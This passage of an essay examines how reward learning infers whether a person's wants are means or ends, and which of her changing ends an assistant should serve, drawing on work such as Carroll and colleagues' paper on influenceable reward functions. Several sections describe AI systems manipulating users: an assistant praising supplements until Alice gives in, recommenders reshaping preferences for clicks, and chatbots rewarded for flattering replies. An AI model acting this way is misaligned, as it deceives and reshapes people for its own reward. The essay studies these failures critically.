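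So far Alice has been roughly rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which includes the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

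Alice makes soup on Sundays. Perhaps she wants nothing, and her planner has her make soup anyway. Perhaps she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it for that reason. Or perhaps she hates everything she does, and her planner always chooses wrongly. Watching her in other kitchens would not rule out any of these explanations, because each can be extended to fit whatever she does there.

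When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because all three explanations are barely longer to write down than the behaviour itself. A realistic account is longer because it has to include her wish for health, her forgetfulness and exactly how much each bias affects her. For any realistic account, there is also an equally simple one in which she wants the opposite and consistently acts against what she wants.

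Their formal results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language for measuring simplicity, and they argue only informally, without a proof, that realistic accounts are more complex. They also point out that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour.

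Such assumptions easily rule out the Alice who hates everything she does. They help less with the other two Alices, one an extreme case of habit and the other of an acquired end. Sensible people who know Alice well could still disagree about whether her soup is a habit or an acquired end.

### Building in assumptions about people

Most replies to this problem add assumptions about how people think. Owain Evans and colleagues, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), model particular failings, such as false beliefs and overweighting the near future, and infer them together with the person's preferences. Rohin Shah and colleagues try to learn the failings from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this work promising. It first assumes that people are nearly rational,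 with random slips, and then adjusts the planner to fit what they do.

A known bias can even help a reward learner infer what someone prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her caution reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better, which reveals her preference.

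A reward learner can mistake a bias it doesn't know about for a preference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. Standard inference assumes that they see everything, but it may still find a reward function that fits their behaviour, such as one with a bonus for driving over ice. A driver who missed the ice because he was watching the traffic cones would then appear to like ice. Similarly, an assistant that assumes Alice thinks about every meal may mistake her inattention for a love of soup.

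Economists often assume that people have correct beliefs, or fix the reward of one option in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a player gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, which let the researchers infer what each player believed about where to serve. The assumption is reasonable for professionals, but if a player had come to love her wide serve for its own sake, the researchers would mistake her attachment for an exaggerated belief that the serve wins points.

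A wrong assumption may be undetectable from the data. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong fixed reward can still fit behaviour perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if people don't decide as the model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it need not be theirs.

### What else could the assistant look at?

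Changes in Alice's beliefs are more informative than years of steady behaviour. If she reads an article saying that vegetables do little for her health, and her willingness to pay for them falls by half, about half of what she was willing to pay probably came from the health benefits she expected. But the assistant needs to know that she read the article and believed it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that medical records often omit things the doctor knew, so a sensible treatment can look like a mistake and mislead the learner. Its method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. An assistant could similarly ask what Alice would have to know for her choices to make sense.

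Her history is a poor guide to why she eats vegetables today, but it may contain accidental devaluation tests. For example, she may once have spent two months on a prescribed diet that met all her nutritional needs and still bought vegetables.

The assistant could also ask Alice why she eats vegetables, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which just changing the order of questions changed how people described their own values. If the assistant asks about her blood pressure first, she will probably mention her health.

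In principle, a reward learner could tell by looking at how Alice decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds a strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want Bob's affection, hope to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. She stays in either way, but the steps of her reasoning would reveal her goal. If the player were a computer program, one could look for its goal in the code, provided the names in it mean what they seem to mean. Nobody can yet read a person's goals from her brain, though Alice might reveal some of her reasoning by thinking aloud while she plans her meals.

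### A devaluation test for an assistant

The assistant can also offer Alice the result without the activity, as long as the offer is honest and she can easily reverse her choice. It might proceed as follows:

1. List what the vegetables might be for, using her history and her own suggestions: health, company at the market, a reputation for eating well.
2. Find out how much she would give up for vegetables now, for example how many extra minutes she would walk to buy them.
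3. Supply one result by another route, such as the supplement, and check that it works and that she believes it does.
4. Keep vegetables as easy to get as before, and ask her to choose what to eat, preferably somewhere that doesn't trigger her usual routine.
5. Measure again what she would give up, and repeat the measurement after a month or two.
6. Do the same for the next result on the list.

If she would walk 18 minutes for vegetables before the supplement and 8 minutes after it, health accounted for about 10 of the 18 minutes. The other 8 may reflect love of vegetables or a goal the assistant hasn't tested yet.

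Suppose the assistant initially thinks vegetables are equally likely to be an end for Alice or only a means. If they are an end, she has a 90% chance of continuing to eat them during the trial. If they are only a means, she still has a 30% chance, because of habit, doubt or a hidden goal. If she keeps eating them, the probability that they are an end rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. A second trial with the same outcome would raise it to 90% if her possible reasons for persisting were independent across trials. But if she persists because she distrusts supplements, repeating the trial with another brand would provide no new evidence.

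| What Alice does | What the assistant might wrongly conclude | What else could explain it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps eating vegetables | They are an end | Habit, compulsion, distrust of the supplement or an untested goal | Change the setting, ask how sure she is, and test another goal |
| Switches at once | They were only a means | She wants them both ways, or is enjoying a novelty | Measure what she would still give up, and ask again later |
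| Says they are for her health | They are only a means | She is repeating the reason she started | Ask in a different order, and compare her answer with her choices |
| Says she loves them | They are an end | She would like to be someone who loves vegetables | See what she gives up for them when nobody is watching |

The test takes weeks of Alice's attention, so the assistant can't run it for everything she buys. It makes most sense before a change that would be hard to undo. It also carries some risk to her health if the supplement doesn't work. Falsely telling her that vegetables are useless would be quicker, but it would deceive her and might put her off something she loves. For many ends, the test can't be run because there is no result to supply separately. For example, nobody can give Allport's reluctant mother whatever she gets from her child without the child.

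The test may also change what it measures. On the fusion account, Alice should gradually enjoy vegetables less once she has another way to stay healthy. If she gives them up after two months, she may still have wanted them for their own sake before the trial.

The assistant can also influence the answer, and may gain by doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. They show that if the new want is easy enough to satisfy, a system can expect to gain by changing a person's behaviour this way, even if it thinks the new behaviour probably doesn't reflect what she wants. An assistant that finds supplements easier to supply than fresh vegetables could praise supplements until Alice gives in, then record that she had only ever wanted vegetables as a means.

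They propose to call an action an override if it leads the person to behave in ways that serve her reward function badly. The assistant can't apply that definition here, because the test is supposed to reveal her reward function. It would be safer to have someone else word the offer, and to train the assistant so that it receives the same reward whichever way Alice chooses.

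## Which of a person's ends should reward learning aim at?

People's ends change, so even an assistant that could tell perfectly which of a person's wants are ends would have to know whether to serve the current ends or earlier ones. Allport's miser learned to save when he was poor, and the musician first practised because a rebuke had stung him. An assistant that served their current ends would guard the miser's hoard and keep the musician's evenings free for playing. One that served their earlier ends might exchange the hoard for a guaranteed income, which protects better against poverty, and tell the musician that he can stop practising because nobody taunts him any more.

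Some researchers think reward learning should aim at the ends people would endorse if they were well informed and had thought carefully. Others think no list of ends can be the target, and that an assistant should instead meet a standard of good assistance. The choice matters most when the assistant can change what people want.

### The ends a person has now

Most reward learning in effect serves the ends a person has when engineers collect her choices. One advantage is that neither the miser nor the musician has to justify what he loves.

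But an assistant may work for someone for years. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function can change, partly because of what the system does. Designers then have to decide which version of her reward function to use when evaluating each day.

Suppose Alice's assistant could start a streak, a count of consecutive days on which she has photographed her vegetables. At first the photographs are a nuisance, and a day with photographs is worth −2 to her. After five days she starts to care about the count, and from then on a day with photographs is worth 3. A day without photographs is always worth 1 to her.

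Over 30 days without the streak, Alice gets 30. With it, she gets 5 × (−2) + 25 × 3 = 65 if we value each day by the ends she has that day. The 30 days of photographs are worth −60 by her original ends and 90 by her new ones. The table applies the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Rule | Which ends judge each day | Does the assistant start the streak? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
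| Real-time reward | Those she has that day | Yes, 65 against 30 | The assistant gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end of the month | Yes, 90 against 30 | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | No, −60 against 30 | It can lock in her old ends |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | No, −60 against 30 | The assistant can't help her improve on them |
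| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has that day, but the assistant must not alter how her ends develop | No | It may allow little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has that day, with no thought for later days | No, −2 against 1 | Later costs stay hidden |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | It depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
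| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have must rate the assistant at least as good as no assistant | No, because her original ends object | It may allow only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follow the first rule. Standard chatbot training resembles the second, since people rate a reply after reading it, and a flattering reply may get a better rating.

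Under the first rule, the assistant's choice depends on how far ahead it plans. Over 12 days, Alice gets 11 with the streak and 12 without it, but over 13 days she gets 14 with it and 13 without it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple model in which a person can change once and never change back. A system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change the person if she is better off on average after the change, by her new ends, than she could have been without it, by her old ones.

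Planning only a short way ahead does not solve the problem. A website that plans only one step ahead may show clickbait, because its plan doesn't account for readers later losing trust in its recommendations.

Aiming only at the ends she had at the start excludes the streak, but it protects bad ends as firmly as good ones. In an example from the same paper, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, though he would if the system turned him into a believer. If engineers had learned his reward function after he became one, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would win him back if he lost interest. Retraining it might not help, because Bob would still be a believer and would ask for the same thing. An assistant trained on the miser's current choices would likewise have an incentive to keep him a miser.

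The numbers in a changing reward function don't show whether the change is good. If the photographs were replaced with violin practice that is dull for five days and then a joy, the numbers would stay the same, so every rule that excludes the streak would also exclude the violin practice. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose numbers would also fit stories in which the influence seems welcome.

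A compromise is to give every version of a person some weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a 2026 paper that argues against freezing people's current values, cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a rational choice should weigh a person's past, present and future values together. If the Alice who cares about the streak gets weight w and the original Alice gets 1 − w, the streak is worth 90w − 60(1 − w), which exceeds 30 when w is above 0.6.

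The example doesn't determine whether w should be 0.5 or 0.7. It also seems odd to count Alice's concern for the streak when deciding whether the assistant should instill it, since she will have that concern only if the assistant does. But the same is true of her love of the violin.

### The earlier ends behind them

Serving someone's earlier ends means treating her acquired ends as strategies that have outlived their purpose. There is a serious argument for doing this, though few people would defend it in the musician's case. A research charity might grow into a huge corporation and come to care about profit, publicity and beating its rivals, each of which it adopted as a goal to pay for research. If the founders could have pressed a button that kept the corporation devoted to research, without any downside, presumably they should have.

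That argument comes from a debate on AI safety forums about how values form. One side argues that the distinction between means and ends is confused. Plants evolved the genes for chlorophyll early, and so many later genes depend on them that they are now hard to replace, but the rest of the plant doesn't exist to serve them. Similarly, on this view, children start with a few vague values and find strategies for serving them. Those strategies become values, which need strategies of their own. The resulting values may be richer than the ones the child began with.

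If that is right, there may be no original set of ends for an assistant to go back to. The charity example is meant to show that the shift from means to ends could be mere drift. Strategies may well become ends in this way, but it doesn't follow that people should welcome the result.

Defenders of crystallisation reply that the button doesn't exist. A company can't hire people without letting them influence its culture, and perhaps a person can't take on a large project without coming to care about it for its own sake. Critics answer that people carry out small plans without acquiring new ends, and ask what makes large plans different. One possible answer is Rigoli's suggestion that treating halfway points as goals makes planning easier, but a planner can drop a halfway point once it has served its purpose.

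Another objection is that many people never come to love their jobs, even after decades of working for the money. Some people also love an activity the first time they try it, with no further purpose in mind. So crystallisation is at best one of several ways to acquire an end.

Critics also point out that means depend on beliefs in a way that ends do not. Learning that vegetables aren't healthy gives Alice a reason to stop eating them only if she was eating them for her health. An assistant needs this distinction to know when correcting a false belief should change what it buys.

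People usually remember which of their goals are only means. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone. *Value systematization*, an essay on how values become coherent, defines strategies as things with only instrumental value, which people typically discard once they stop being useful. But a supermarket trip is a short errand, whereas the best candidates for acquired ends, such as the musician's playing, took years.

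Anyone who prefers earlier ends also has to say how far back to go. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on terminal values, friendship and curiosity once served to spread our ancestors' genes and have since become ends, a process called "subgoal stomp". People don't want an assistant that encourages friendship only when it leads to more descendants. We could go back only as far as ends the person herself once held, but then reward learning would still aim at the musician's earlier end of escaping humiliation.

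Serving an early ambition can also leave someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from Parfit about Derek, who longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that kept serving his first ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he hated it.

The case for targeting a person's earlier ends is strongest when the person still holds them. If the miser still saves because he fears poverty, a guaranteed income would give him what he wants. But if he no longer fears poverty and simply loves money, an assistant that targeted his earlier end would be serving one he no longer has.

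### The ends a person would endorse on reflection

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more modest version for a single person, in which the assistant serves the preferences she would have if she were better informed, and considers it a partial solution.

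It handles the musician well, since he would almost certainly still love his instrument after thinking about the old rebuke. As with Brandt's test, reflection might weaken the miser's love of money or strengthen it. The assistant would have to predict which, since the miser hasn't yet done that reflection.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a deeper difficulty, which is that a person's ends can change without becoming better informed. When she learns a fact, her later preferences are better informed than her earlier ones. But she may also practise an art so that she will come to appreciate it, or drift into a new way of life, and both her old and new ends may hold up on reflection. Asking what she would want with full information then gives the assistant two answers and no way to choose between them.

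Reflection may also leave bad ends in place. Chang's workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) describes Adam, an unapologetic narcissist. Correcting his logical and factual errors might leave him as narcissistic as before. Chang argues that preferences can guide an AI system only if they respond to human values, so the values should be the target. This view gives a designer grounds to refuse Adam's request to humiliate a colleague. It is less helpful with a miser who harms nobody, because people disagree about whether his thrift responds to anything of value.

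A defender of reflection can accept that Adam's case shows the need for limits that protect other people. Within those limits, the assistant could ask Alice before it starts anything whether she would like to become someone who cares about a streak of photographs, and whether she would like to become someone who loves the violin. Many people would say no to the first and yes to the second, even though the two cases have the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express such preferences about one's own preferences, and suggest adding one.

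Asking in advance wouldn't have helped everyone. Allport's reluctant mother would probably have said she didn't want to become devoted to her child. People are often poor judges of ends they haven't yet acquired, so while a refusal is a good reason for an assistant not to create an end, it is a weak reason to remove one that has already formed.

The assistant also has to know whether someone's ends have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw six of the choices repeatedly over three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same choice between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

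Some of these people seemed to simplify how they decided, for example by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others seemed to change their choices at random, perhaps because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore arbitrary ones, but they found that choices alone don't show which kind a change is.

Two weeks is too short for most acquired ends to develop, so the study mainly shows how much noise to expect. If Alice picked the "wrong" dinner 10% of the time by chance, the probability of her doing so at least once in ten dinners would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An assistant that inferred a new end from every surprising dinner would soon be acting on choices she made by chance.

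### No fixed reward function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for an assistant that helps with a person's whole life. They accept reward functions for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade price against quality. For anything broader, they would train the assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant. It would still learn what each person wants, but would use this as information for doing its job.

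They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When a company pays people to compare a chatbot's replies, it usually asks which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless. The answers are judgements about what makes a good reply, and may have little to do with what the raters want in their own lives.

A good assistant, on their account, admits that it may be wrong about a person's values and lets those values grow. It doesn't manipulate the person or pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. So it would leave the musician to his music. It could tell the miser about a guaranteed income, and then respect his decision.

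Much here depends on the rule "don't manipulate", and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between legitimate and illegitimate ways of changing someone's values. They think society should settle the standards together, but that could take a long time, and companies are already selling assistants. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people help their friends tolerably well without a theory of which influences are legitimate, though companies, unlike friends, can earn money by keeping someone's attention.

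Chang's draft proposes that when neither option is better overall, a machine should hand the choice back to the person, because people's values develop partly through how they respond to such hard choices. Suppose the musician is offered a well-paid post that would leave him little time to play. An assistant with a reward function might score the post at 8.7 and the music at 9, and decline on his behalf. On this view, the assistant would be helping to decide what he comes to care about.

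This gives the assistant a reason to leave some decisions alone even when it predicts them correctly. But hard choices are difficult to recognise. Giving up the vegetables may be trivial for one Alice and hard for another, and the two may behave identically until someone asks.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that designers aim for people's wants to develop well. They describe wants in layers, from momentary urges and practical goals up to identity and lasting values, and cite research in which ordinary use of tools and media changes what people want. They argue that designers should regulate an AI system's influence so that people's values stay coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection, and free from manipulation.

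Their approach suits the case of the streak because it focuses on the change in Alice. It could also give an assistant a lot of power over her, since a system that steers how her wants develop may control more of her life than one that only does what she wants. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns already deliberately shape what people want. But a parent can read a school's curriculum and complain about it, whereas a personal assistant works on one person in private.

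An assistant also can't avoid the problem by having no influence. If it lists soup first, Alice will probably eat more soup. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and admit that this baseline is hard to define in practice. For an assistant that already plans someone's meals, doing nothing would be a large change.

### When the assistant can do the activity

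Suppose the musician earns his living from recordings, and an assistant can produce in a minute a recording that would have taken him an afternoon. It can deliver both the income and the music without his playing. The table compares what each target would permit in his case, the miser's and Alice's.

| Target | Exchange the miser's hoard for a guaranteed income | Make the musician's recordings for him | Start Alice's streak |
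|---|---|---|---|
| Ends they have now | No | Only if he keeps his time to play | No, unless the assistant also counts the ends it expects to create |
| Earlier ends | Yes | Yes, and he may as well stop playing | Only if it makes her healthier |
| Ends they would endorse on reflection | Only if he would approve once informed | Only if he would not miss making them | Only if she would approve of coming to care about it |
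| A good assistant's standards | Explain the option and let him decline | Offer, and ask which parts he wants to keep | Ask first, and make it easy to stop |

The musician's answer may differ for different parts of the work. He might gladly hand over the editing but not the playing, or he might enjoy playing for friends but dislike the studio. An assistant that treats "making recordings" as one activity will take over too much of it or too little.

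It can also take away an activity indirectly. If the musician plays in a quartet and the other three let their assistants make the recordings, he may lose the quartet even though he still has his instrument. Each of the others made a choice that suited them and that they could reverse, but he can't bring the quartet back alone. An assistant that considers only its own user's ends will miss this kind of loss, whichever of those ends it serves.

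### What can be undone

An assistant that doesn't know which target is right can still prefer actions that people can reverse. Suppose it could have Alice's vegetables delivered already chopped. It is 80% sure that she chops them only so she can eat them, in which case the change is worth 3 a week to her. If she has come to love the chopping, the change is worth −9 a week.

If the assistant makes the change permanent, she can expect to gain 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 a week, or about 31 over a year. If it tries the change for four weeks and then lets her choose, she can expect to gain 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 during the trial. She then keeps the change only if it suits her, so she can expect to gain 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 a week, or about 115 over the other 48 weeks. The trial is worth nearly four times as much as the permanent change, although the first four weeks are the same.

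The calculation assumes that Alice can go back and that, after four weeks, she still knows whether she wants to. Vegetables are easy to put back on a shopping list, but a musician who stops playing for a year may lose his skill and his place in the quartet. He may also stop wanting to play, and so honestly report no loss. Although his report would be good evidence about his ends after that year, it would be poor evidence about whether the assistant should have taken the music away.

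For this reason the assistant should ask both before and after a trial, and the activity should come back at the end unless the person chooses otherwise. If she had to request its return, the assistant could mistake forgetfulness for approval. It also shouldn't repeat the offer until she gives in, since the miser who hears about guaranteed incomes every week may eventually sign just to stop the offers.

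New ends can be hard to undo. A company can easily delete Alice's streak, but if she has come to care about it, she will feel the loss, much as the miser would feel the loss of his coins. A rule that protects present ends would then require the company to keep the streak because she wants it, even though the company made her want it and should never have started the streak without asking her.

That doesn't justify deleting the streak overnight. The company could tell her how it came about and let her pause it for a month without losing her count. If she then asks for it back, she has at least chosen it with some knowledge of where it came from. As with the offer of a supplement, the company should not earn more from one answer than the other.

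A simpler rule would let a streak expire after a few weeks unless the user renews it. Learning the violin doesn't require such a rule, because a beginner who doesn't come to like it can stop without getting a warning that she is about to lose her streak.
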